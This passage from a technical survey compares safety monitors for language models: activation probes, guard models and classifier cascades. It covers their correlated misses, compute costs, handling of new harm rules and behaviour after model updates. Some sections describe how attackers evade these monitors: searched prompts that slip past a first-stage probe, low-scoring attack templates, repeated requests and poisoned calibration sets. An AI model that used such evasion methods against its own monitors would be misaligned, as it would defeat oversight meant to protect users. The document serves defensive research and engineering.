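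p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

of attacks. Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, and positive if an attack that passes one detector is more likely to pass the other.

If each detector misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 5.5% (1% + 0.5 × 9%). With a correlation of 1 it is 10%, so the second detector adds nothing.

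Even at a correlation of 0.5, the second detector stops almost half of the attacks that the first one misses. But it also adds false positives. If each detector flags 0.1% of harmless traffic and they rarely flag the same exchanges, the system flags almost 0.2%. To get back to 0.1%, the operator has to raise the thresholds, which makes both detectors miss more attacks.

A low correlation can also be misleading, because ρ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If the guard misses 2% of attacks and the probe misses 20%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.29. At that value, the probe misses every attack that the guard misses, so it is useless as a backup.

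*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for detectors that block dangerous actions by AI agents, such as deleting a production database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% were missed by both. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. The correlation between their errors was about 0.43. A set of text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect from independent errors.

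Improving one detector did not necessarily improve the combination. Yang's added rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but they caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. These results come from stored actions, with no attacker adapting to the detectors. A probe is probably more like a second judge than like the rules, since it also depends on a language model's representation of the text.

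### Evidence that probes and guards complement each other

Cunningham and colleagues also used the Spearman correlation to measure how similarly the probe and the two guards ranked the stored weapons exchanges by score. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger guard than between the two guards. All three detectors learned from the same pool of examples, so the researchers suggest that the probe uses signals that the guards do not.

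They then merged pairs of detectors by taking a weighted average of their scores before the sigmoid:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂.

The probe and the larger guard together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Merging the two guards takes more compute but helped only modestly.

Averaging the two detectors' scores can catch attacks that each would miss alone. Suppose each detector needs a threshold of 4 to keep its false-positive rate at 0.1%. Harmless exchanges that score high on one detector often score low on the other, so their average scores are less extreme. If the harmless scores are independent and normally distributed around 0, the average needs a threshold of only about 2.8 for the same false-positive rate. An attack that scores 3 on both detectors would then be flagged by the average, although each detector alone would miss it.

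The researchers chose the weight α separately for each pair to minimise successful attacks on the test set, which makes the merged results look better than they would on new data. But for the probe and the larger guard, equal weights did almost as well, so tuning α probably explains little of that pair's gain.

The Spearman correlation measures how similarly the two detectors rank all the exchanges, so it is also not the same quantity as the ρ in the formula. Two detectors could rank the obvious attacks differently yet miss the same few difficult ones. The gain from merging is therefore better evidence of complementary errors than the correlation is.

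*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found a similar benefit on a different task. A fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model did worse than the probe, but the two combined did better than the probe alone.

The benefit in Anthropic's test may not come from reading the protected model's activations. The probe used Claude Sonnet 4, while both guards came from smaller models. A separate guard fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 might have complemented the smaller guard just as well. Anthropic had such a guard and used its scores to train the probe, but the published comparison of combined systems does not include that guard.

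### Three ways to measure shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed reached a more discouraging result in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, using the seven safeguards that they attacked on Vicuna. They argue that people often confuse three quantities:

- whether an attacker can get the same harmful requests answered past each safeguard, using different prompts for each;
- whether two safeguards miss the same prompts;
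- how many attacks succeed when someone attacks the assembled system.

#### The same requests

For each pair of safeguards, the researchers compared which of 100 harmful requests the genetic search could get answered. As a baseline, they ran the search three times with no safeguard, because some requests are easier to get answered regardless of the safeguard. The results of these three runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62.

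Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was 0.026 above the baseline, far less than the uncertainty in either figure, so no pair was distinguishable from two runs of the same attack against an unprotected model. Accounting for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard removed 71% of the average correlation among these pairs.

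Pairs that included the guard had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values are weak evidence that the guard failed independently of the others. The correlation between the guard and the middle-layer probe was 0.06, mainly because so little got past the guard. The search succeeded on 3% of attempts against the guard and 73% against the probe, and with rates that far apart, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.11.

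#### The same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts, which came from the searches against each safeguard and the unprotected model. The early-layer probe and a filter for improbable text had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. They recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison, so that safeguards that block nothing are not mistaken for safeguards that miss the same attacks.

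The guard blocked 786 of the 800 prompts, which left at most 14 on which a probe could have helped it.

#### The assembled system

An operator might predict how often attacks will succeed against a combination of safeguards by attacking each one separately and counting the requests that got past all of them. The table compares this prediction with the results of attacking the combined system.

| Combination | Best single safeguard | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success |
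|---|---|---|---|
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The prediction was too optimistic for every system except the full one, against which too few attacks succeeded to tell. Adding the early-layer probe to the middle-layer probe gave no measurable additional protection.

Predictions of false refusals were too optimistic as well. The predicted rate was 60%, the share of harmless benchmark prompts that at least one safeguard refused by itself, but the assembled system refused 83%. It refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which can affect what the others do. A probe and a guard that only classify text should not interact in this way. None of the pairs the researchers assembled and attacked combined a probe with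 a guard, so the size of the gap between predicted and actual results is unknown for that combination.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Anthropic measured how detectors score the same stored exchanges. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main result is about which requests an attacker can get answered after adapting to each safeguard. A probe and a guard may miss different stored prompts, but a persistent attacker can still get the same request past each of them by changing the prompt.

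The studies also use different baselines. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether pairs of safeguards share more failures than the attack produces on its own. They found no evidence of this, but stress that the result does not make the safeguards independent. Anthropic tested whether a probe overlaps with a guard less than another guard does. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not make that comparison because they had only one guard.

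The probes also differed greatly in strength. Anthropic's probe missed about 1.4% of the stored attacks, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's better probe blocked almost none of the prompts from the genetic search. A detector that cannot detect an attack cannot make up for another detector's mistakes on it, even if their designs are very different.

### What a cascade costs

Merging the scores of a probe and a guard on every exchange costs as much as running the guard alone, plus the tiny cost of the probe. A cascade's average cost per exchange is

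C = c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. Harmful exchanges are so rare that f depends almost entirely on harmless traffic.

A probe suits the first stage because it adds almost no compute. In Anthropic's cascade of two guards, the smaller guard used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the larger guard uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the smaller guard accounts for 77% of that. In the later system, a probe replaced the smaller guard and escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the total was about 0.055 units. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

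On stored data, a cascade of a probe and a guard reportedly beat the guard alone with a hundredth of its compute. By the formula, this means escalating about 1% of exchanges to the guard. At the 5.5% escalation rate seen in real traffic, the cascade uses about 18 times less compute than running the guard on every exchange.

### Four ways to combine the stages

The formula gives the compute the system uses but not its accuracy, which depends on what exchanges the first stage escalates and how the system then classifies them.

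| Cascade | What the first stage escalates | How the system decides escalated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 tests | Everything above a low threshold | The second stage decides alone |
| Google DeepMind | Scores between two thresholds | The prompted Gemini model decides alone |
| High-stakes study | Scores closest to the median | Equal average of the two scores |
| Anthropic, production system | Everything above a low threshold | 55% probe score, 45% guard score |

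Anthropic's 2025 design blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. Under this rule, positive correlation between the detectors' misses reduces the number of missed attacks, whereas it increases that number when either flag is enough to block. The next table shows the effect for two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks.

| Correlation between misses | Attacks missed if either detector can block | Attacks missed if both must flag |
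|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

To avoid these extra misses, the operator sets the first threshold so low that the first stage misses very few attacks. False positives fall because both detectors now have to flag a harmless exchange to produce one.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw this benefit in cascades whose second stage was a classifier as large as the protected model. With a moving-average probe or one retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute of that classifier alone, with no significant loss of detection. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier. The researchers attribute this to uncorrelated errors, since the first stage filtered out many harmless exchanges that the second would have wrongly flagged, but few real attacks.

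The best first stage depended on how much compute the cascade could use, and the probe was the better choice when the limit was below 5% of the protected model's compute. In the researchers' illustrative figures, the retrained layer uses 4.25% of that compute and the probe uses 0.1%. With a 5% limit, the second stage could therefore check 0.75% of exchanges if the first stage is the retrained layer, or 4.9% if it is the probe.

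### The Gemini cascade

In Kramár and colleagues' system, a probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and labels those above an upper threshold as attacks. A language model classifies the prompts in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the combined system had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

The confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most of the settings the researchers tried. The researchers also compared the settings on the test data, which tends to overstate the best one's performance. The evidence that the cascade can match Flash with less compute is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

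The paper gives two figures for the share of prompts Flash has to judge at the setting with the lowest error, 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If every call cost the same, a fiftieth of the cost would mean Flash judged 2% of prompts, so the cost figure may refer to a different setting.

The error increased when Flash received more prompts than at the best setting, which suggests the probe was right about some clear cases that Flash got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

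The published curves show only overall error, not how many narratives the cascade missed. The probe alone missed 42% of them. Flash could correct only the misses that scored between the thresholds, so any narrative the probe classified as harmless with high confidence would still get through.

### When a second stage helps less

The high-stakes study also found that cascades of a probe and a language model matched the accuracy of a language model alone with a third to half of the compute. In one cascade, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B judged only the 40% of conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, and the combination did as well as the fine-tuned model did alone on all of them. The cascades did not beat the strongest language model, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B.

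Escalating scores near the median suited these test sets because half of the conversations were high-stakes. Such conversations are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so the median conversation there would be clearly low-stakes, and an operator who copied this rule would use most of the second stage's compute on easy cases.

Combining stages can also reduce accuracy. *CT0* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model that gives a quick classification and writes a full answer only when the quick one is uncertain. On tasks where one mode was much stronger, this two-stage cascade did worse than that mode alone. It lost 14.2 points on detecting refusals, where the quick classification was nearly perfect.

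### Attacks that never reach the guard

The main risk of a cascade is that an attack that evades the first stage never reaches the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a first stage that is only slightly worse on ordinary test data could give an attacker a large advantage if it is easier to evade.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how large the difference could be. Their genetic search produced 100 prompts designed to get past the middle-layer probe. With that probe in place, 73 got harmful answers from Vicuna, the same number as with no detector, but only 2 did with the guard in place. Running both detectors on every prompt would have stopped almost all of these attacks. In a cascade with the probe first, at the same threshold, the guard would have received none of the 100 prompts, and 73 would have succeeded.

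A real first stage would use a lower threshold and might escalate some of these prompts. The attacker could then search for prompts that score even lower.

Some attack templates lower a detector's score far more than others. *False Floors* (2026) studied systems that send only risky-looking requests to a costlier model. In that study, one model flagged 99–100% of attacks in three templates but only 6.7% in another. That template was also the most successful at getting harmful answers, so an attacker who discovered it would use it every time.

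Anthropic's production system is harder to evade than a check on the prompt alone because its probe also scores the reply, so an attacker has to keep the score low until the harmful answer is complete. But red-teamers never tested the same probe and guard running side by side on every exchange, so it is unknown how much protection is lost by using a cascade instead.

An operator can lower the first threshold to send more attacks to the guard, but this uses more compute. Escalating 20% of traffic instead of 5.5% would more than triple the compute used by Anthropic's system. Kramár and colleagues point out that if exchanges are escalated at random, attackers can send the same request repeatedly until they get a favourable result.

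## New kinds of harm: rewriting a policy or retraining a probe

A new cipher can disguise a request for a known harm, such as bomb-making instructions. A detector that can decode the cipher has already learned to flag the request. A request involving a new category of harm may be in plain English, but nothing in the detector's training or instructions marks it as forbidden.

### One new rule, three detectors

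Suppose a company decides that its chatbot must not give unlicensed financial advice. The chatbot may explain what an index fund is, but it must not tell a user to move a pension into one.

If a guard model reads its policy with every conversation, the company can cover a new kind of harm by adding a rule, including its exceptions, to that policy. The rule applies from the next conversation on, and the guard's weights stay the same.

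With a constitutional classifier, the company adds personal financial advice to the forbidden list and general financial education to the allowed list. It then generates new synthetic examples from both lists and retrains the classifier.

To fit a new probe's weights, the company needs labelled conversations. The fitting is quick, but the choice of examples matters a great deal. If the harmful examples all mention money and the harmless ones are all about cooking and travel, the probe can score perfectly by detecting any talk of money. Each probe adds so little compute that the company can leave its old probes unchanged and run the new one beside them, but their false positives add up. If 55 probes each flagged a different 0.1% of harmless traffic, together they would flag 5.5%.

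The guard that needs no training examples still needs test examples. If it catches 45 of 50 forbidden replies, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 78% to 97%. Thresholds also need checking. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe's threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and recommends recalibrating on the operator's own data.

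### Guards and unfamiliar rules

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to apply whatever rules an operator supplies. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded these to 5,000 with language models, and combined and paraphrased them into 40,000 policies. A typical rule forbids the chatbot from offering discounts or requires it to mention an award. Language models wrote conversations that followed or broke each policy. The 543 test conversations used rules that were not in the training policies.

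The eight-billion-parameter DynaGuard had an F1 score of 73.1% on these unseen rules, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.9% for WildGuard and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. A guard that flagged every conversation would score 66.7% if half of them broke a rule. The test was hard, with a median of ten rules per policy and as many as 91. Some rules had nothing to do with harm, such as a limit on the number of sentences, so Llama Guard's score probably understates how well it would handle a new harm.

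The researchers also trained Qwen3 4B on different data to find out where the ability comes from. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful replies in WildGuard's test set and for detecting violations of unseen rules.

| Training data | Harmful replies | Unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety datasets | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| Varied policies | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Equal mix | 77.2% | 66.7% |
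| Equal mix, with twice as many fine-tuning examples | 74.5% | 71.8% |

Training on harm alone barely helped the model follow other rules, but training on varied policies that left out the usual safety categories raised its score on harmful replies by 27 points. This is fairly direct evidence that a guard can learn to apply rules in general, including one it wasn't trained on. However, the underlying Qwen model's earlier training surely covered the idea of harmful content, so the harms were absent only from the guard's training.

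OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a stricter test. Each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger guard got 46.3% right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The general model that OpenAI turned into the larger guard got 32.5%, so training the model to apply policies helped here too.

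An accuracy of 46% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If a guard judged each of ten policies correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all ten right 46% of the time. OpenAI doesn't specify how many policies it supplied or whether the guards had trained on them, so the result provides little evidence about how guards handle an entirely new category.

### Verdicts that survive the removal of the rule

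A guard can give the right verdict without using the relevant policy rule. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by taking content that violated a policy and deleting only the rules it violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe".

After the rule was removed, DynaGuard, the specialised guard, changed its verdict to safe in only 36% of cases. Plain Qwen3 4B did so in 64%, and the same model with step-by-step reasoning in 82%. If the company obtained a licence and deleted its rule on financial advice, a guard like DynaGuard might keep blocking the advice.

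Li and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the models' priors about what content is unsafe. Those priors can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers removed the entire policy, the models mostly answered "safe" and their F1 scores fell below 6%. DynaGuard apparently needed some policy before it would flag anything, but not necessarily the rule that applied. Some of the remaining rules may also have covered the same content. Plain Qwen had an F1 of only 26.9% with the full policy, so its 64% may overstate its performance if the figure includes violations it had missed from the start.

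The order of the rules mattered as well. Shuffling them lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning version of Qwen stayed at about 77%. Li and colleagues' own guard, LPG, must name the broken rule, and no list of rules is repeated during its training. It averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times faster than the reasoning model, but the benchmarks came from sources that also supplied training data.

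Image guards have a similar weakness. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that models often detect risky content in a picture but do not consistently change their verdict when the policy changes.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports more favourable results for prompted general models, whose verdicts on the actions of AI agents clearly depended on the policy they were given. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the five models changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts. All but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe.

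The models also reacted to wording alone. Weng and colleagues rewrote policies, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning had not changed. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, after subtracting the rate at which verdicts changed when a model saw the same prompt again. The largest model tested, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no change beyond that repeat rate. A company adding a rule would benefit from wording it several ways and comparing the verdicts before choosing one.

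Two newer guards, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) and *SingGuard* (2026), come with a default list of harms that operators can extend, narrow or replace when they run the model. SingGuard's training includes counterfactual labels, presumably the verdicts the same content would get under a different policy.

### Revising a constitution

Sharma and colleagues' red-teamed prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then wrote a new constitution for chemical weapons alone and trained new classifiers on data generated from it. The new system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from training, compared with 14% for the unguarded model.

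This shows that the method can be applied to a different list, but chemical weapons were not a new harm, because the first list had covered them. The classifiers had also trained on that category before the test, so only the jailbreaks were new to them. The researchers chose the thresholds that maximised detection on their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high.

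They also changed several other things. The new classifiers came from a smaller model, and their training data had a longer list of harmless topics and more kinds of disguise. Another result helps isolate the effect of the constitution. When they applied the improved method to the original subject, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of real traffic, whereas the chemical-weapons version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The two measures differ slightly, but they suggest that the false-positive rate has to be measured again for each new constitution.

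The extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. A classifier for financial advice would probably also refuse some innocent questions about money, so the allowed list matters as much as the forbidden one. Sharma and colleagues call the method rapid but don't say how long a revision takes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, which covered only biological weapons.

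### How many labels a probe needs

The same synthetic data could train a probe. Without it, the company has to find and label real conversations. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) examined how many it would need. Working at OpenAI, they used a version of GPT-4o and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for categories such as harassment and violence. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o directly whether each passage belonged to a given category and used the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No".

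Asking the model worked better than an ordinary probe on the last token when there were few labels, but the probe overtook it once there were enough. The paper plots the crossover but does not give a number for it. The size of the dataset sets a rough upper limit, since the training portion can have contained only about 600 harassment passages and 900 violent ones. A company can therefore expect to need between a handful and several hundred examples of the new harm, plus as many harmless ones.

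The researchers put little effort into wording their question and did not let the model reason before answering, so a better prompt would raise that estimate of how many labels a probe needs. They also observed informally that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) used fewer examples. It trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, using 10 harmful prompts and 10 ordinary instructions per probe. Accuracy on held-out examples was high, but each probe was tested on only two examples, a tenth of its 20 prompts. The ordinary instructions also differed from the harmful prompts in topic and tone. For the company, this would be like training a probe on pension advice and cake recipes.

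None of these experiments trains a probe on some kinds of harm and tests it on another. Fomin's tests come closest. The probe in those tests became much less accurate on plain harmful requests when its training data left them out. A probe can learn a new rule only from examples, so there is little reason to expect one trained on weapons to react to pension advice.

### Asking about the new category

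Appending a question lets the probe receive the rule as text. If the question describes unlicensed financial advice, the protected model's activations at the end of the question should reflect an answer about that category. The probe then only has to learn how to read that answer and where to set the threshold.

Tillman and Mossing found that this *prompted probing* needed the fewest labels of the methods they tested, though its lead over an ordinary probe shrank when labels were plentiful. Prompted probes also did at least as well as ordinary ones when trained on English and tested on other languages, or trained on one conversation format and tested on another. These tests changed the form of the text but not the harm.

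Putting the question after the conversation also makes it practical to monitor many categories. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens and each of ten questions has 40. If the question comes first, the model must process the whole conversation again for each category, which takes 10,400 tokens. If the question comes last, the model can process the conversation once and then each question separately, which takes 1,400. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question last worked almost as well as putting the category both before and after the text.

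On the first day, with no labels, the company can use the model's "Yes" or "No" as the detector. Once it has enough labeled examples, it can switch to a probe on the same question. It would have to train a separate probe for each category, because the study did not test whether a probe trained on a question about harassment also works on a question about money.

### Turning the rule into a direction

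Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, go further and compute part of the classifier from the rule's text. A separate language model converts each rule into a few perpendicular directions and each conversation into a vector z of length 1. If the columns of U are the directions for one rule, the score is

e = ‖Uᵀz‖²,

which is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along those directions. If z is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the rule has only the first axis, the score is 0.36. The model combines the scores for all the rules into one verdict.

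To add a rule, an operator supplies its description and the model computes new directions. Bei and colleagues tried this with the policies of the Aegis 2.0 dataset. With no labelled examples from Aegis, the model's detection reached 92% of the level it achieved when trained on all the datasets together. Identifying which rule a reply had broken was much harder without labelled examples, but with 50 per rule, the model reached 93% of its joint-training level on that task.

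Hoover and colleagues note that Aegis covers the usual safety categories as well as less common ones such as copyright and unauthorised advice, so much of the 92% may come from familiar harms. PolicyMem also runs its own language model, so it lacks a probe's main advantage, which is needing little extra compute.

### Time, examples and accuracy

| Route | What the developer supplies | Time | Closest evidence on accuracy |
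|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-reading guard | The text of the rule | Hours | F1 of 73.1% on unseen rules (DynaGuard) |
| Constitutional classifier | Two revised lists and tens of thousands of synthetic examples | Unpublished | 95% of jailbreaks blocked, after training on the category |
| Ordinary probe | Up to several hundred labelled examples of the harm | Labelling, then a quick fit | Better than asking GPT-4o, given enough labels |
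| Probe with an appended question | A question and fewer labels | Less labelling, but extra tokens in use | At least as good as an ordinary probe |

The figure of hours comes from the technology site Maginative, whose article *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* contrasts it with weeks for older methods. The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't show whether rewriting a policy or retraining a probe is more accurate. The high-stakes study suggests that fitting a probe adds little time, so most of the difference between the two comes from collecting the examples.

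A company that runs a cascade also has to make sure the new kind of harm reaches the guard. OpenAI, for example, uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its policy-reading model examines. A first stage trained on weapons is unlikely to pass on pension advice, even if the guard's policy clearly forbids it. Until the first stage is trained on the new category, the company would have to send the guard a random sample of traffic, or every conversation about money. It could then train a new probe on the guard's verdicts, as Anthropic did with a guard's scores, but the probe would also learn the guard's mistakes unless people checked some of the verdicts first.

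## Moving a probe to a new model version or setting

A new version of the protected model changes the activations a probe reads, even if the rules and the attacks stay the same. The probe therefore usually needs refitting, or at least a new threshold, whereas a guard model can classify the new version's conversations from the first day.

### Why a probe's weights belong to one model

Two models can represent the same information along different directions. Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers. In the old model, harmful requests lie near (2, 0) and harmless ones near (−2, 0), so a probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0 separates them perfectly. In a new model trained from scratch, harmful requests lie near (0, 2) and harmless ones near (0, −2). The two groups are just as far apart, but the old probe uses only the first number, so it gives every request a score near 0.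 A probe with weights (0, 1) would separate them perfectly.

Training does little to favor one arrangement of a model's activations over another, because rotating them all and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's text unchanged. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, even though the two models have the same width and number of layers.

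A new version built from the same base model usually keeps more of the old arrangement of activations. If the axis in the example rotates by only 30°, harmful requests lie near (1.73, 1) and harmless ones near (−1.73, −1). The old probe scores them 1.73 and −1.73, so the separation is cos 30°, or about 87%, of the original.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* measured rotations of 17° to 35° between four base models and the chat and reasoning models derived from them. When probes trained on the base models were used on the derived models, their AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On the reasoning models, they kept 88–98% of the separation that a new probe would get, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes don't read. The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether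 a probe still works, and developers have to test the probe itself.

### Refitting the probe or mapping the activations

The simplest remedy is to run the stored training texts through the new model and fit the probe's weights again. The old labels still apply because they describe the texts. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic built one probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for its tests on stored attacks and another on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its production system. A guard doesn't have to be built on the model it protects. Anthropic used guards fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 to protect both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

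Refitting usually works because the new model still separates harmful from harmless texts. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC lost after fine-tuning. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes for true and false statements made fewer errors on the later versions of OLMo 3 than on the base model, given the same number of training labels. A probe that reads replies may also need new training texts, since the new version may write differently from the models that wrote the old ones.

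A developer can instead keep the old probe and translate the new activations. They run the same unlabelled texts through both models and find a matrix A that turns each new activation vector x′ into an estimate of the old one. The old probe then computes its score from Ax′. In the first example, A would rotate (0, 2) back to (2, 0). The same matrix works for every probe on that layer, which helps a developer who runs dozens of them. In Duan's tests, this method brought probes for harmful requests back to an AUROC of 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update.

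Bakker and Louizos describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of 600 reference texts, which avoids fitting a matrix. The angles stay the same if the axes rotate, because all the vectors rotate together. The method also works when the two models have different widths. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict Llama Guard's verdicts on models' replies to BeaverTails prompts. These probes had an AUROC of 0.949 on the model that supplied their training data and 0.864 on other models in the same pool.

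Results were worse on some models outside the pool, with an AUROC of 0.630 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.575 on GPT-OSS 20B. Those figures are uncertain because the newer models gave few unsafe replies. Even so, refitting the probe is the safer choice for a developer who still has the labelled texts.

### Which updates a probe survives

Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then changed the models without changing the probes. The changes included quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA). Some of the fine-tuning used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a quantised model.

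| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Tests in which AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% |

These figures cover four monitoring tasks. Across all the changes, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 36% of tests of harmful-request probes and 57% of tests of personal-information probes.

Smaller numerical changes affect probes even less than quantisation does. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varied the numerical precision and the number of requests a server processes together. Probe accuracy moved by at most 0.47 percentage points on prompts. On replies it moved by up to 2.35 points, because the changes altered the text the model wrote.

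Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found much smaller losses of AUROC than Duan did. In 18 tests on public model updates, including full version changes, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. One possible reason is that Duan's probes read the last token of the formatted prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged activations over many tokens. When Shire and Kim read the last token instead, AUROC fell by 0.048 in one test, but they also chose new layers for that test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the token. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar difference with probes for a text's authorship, which transferred well between versions when they read activations at the text itself but less well when they read them where the model forms its answer.

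#### The threshold can fail while AUROC stays the same

Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, but it can change the false positive rate at a fixed threshold. For example, if scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of those prompts. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same threshold flags about 15%.

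Shire and Kim saw almost exactly this when they moved a probe from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table shows this update and four others, all with the probe and threshold unchanged.

| Update | False-positive rate, as a multiple of the old rate | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
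| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B chat to Qwen2.5 7B chat | 1.03 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training stage | 0.91 | 82.8%, 81.4% | 0.987, 0.987 |

(The multiples are averages over many random splits of the data, so the first differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

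The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The second row is the most dangerous case, because the probe lost half its detections while raising fewer false alarms for users to complain about. In the base-to-chat tests, Shire and Kim gave the chat models plain text without their usual formatting, which may have caused part of the change.

Even light fine-tuning can change how many harmless prompts a probe flags at a fixed threshold. After 25 training steps on safety data, a probe set to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged 21% at the worst layer. The same number of steps on general instructions raised the rate to only 1.6%. Longer training did not make the problem worse.

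The developer can reset the threshold without new labels by running about 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. In nine tests, this brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target, but it doesn't always restore detection. On one dataset, the probe for the Mistral chat model caught 62.6% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 71.3% before the update. Developers who map the activations still need to reset the threshold. With one common way of fitting the matrix, the false-positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test.

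The stored prompts must also be protected from tampering. A 1% limit allows ten flags in 1,000 prompts. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those prompts use up all ten flags, and the new threshold ends up above every harmless prompt's score. With the threshold set this way, the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

#### Changes of system prompt

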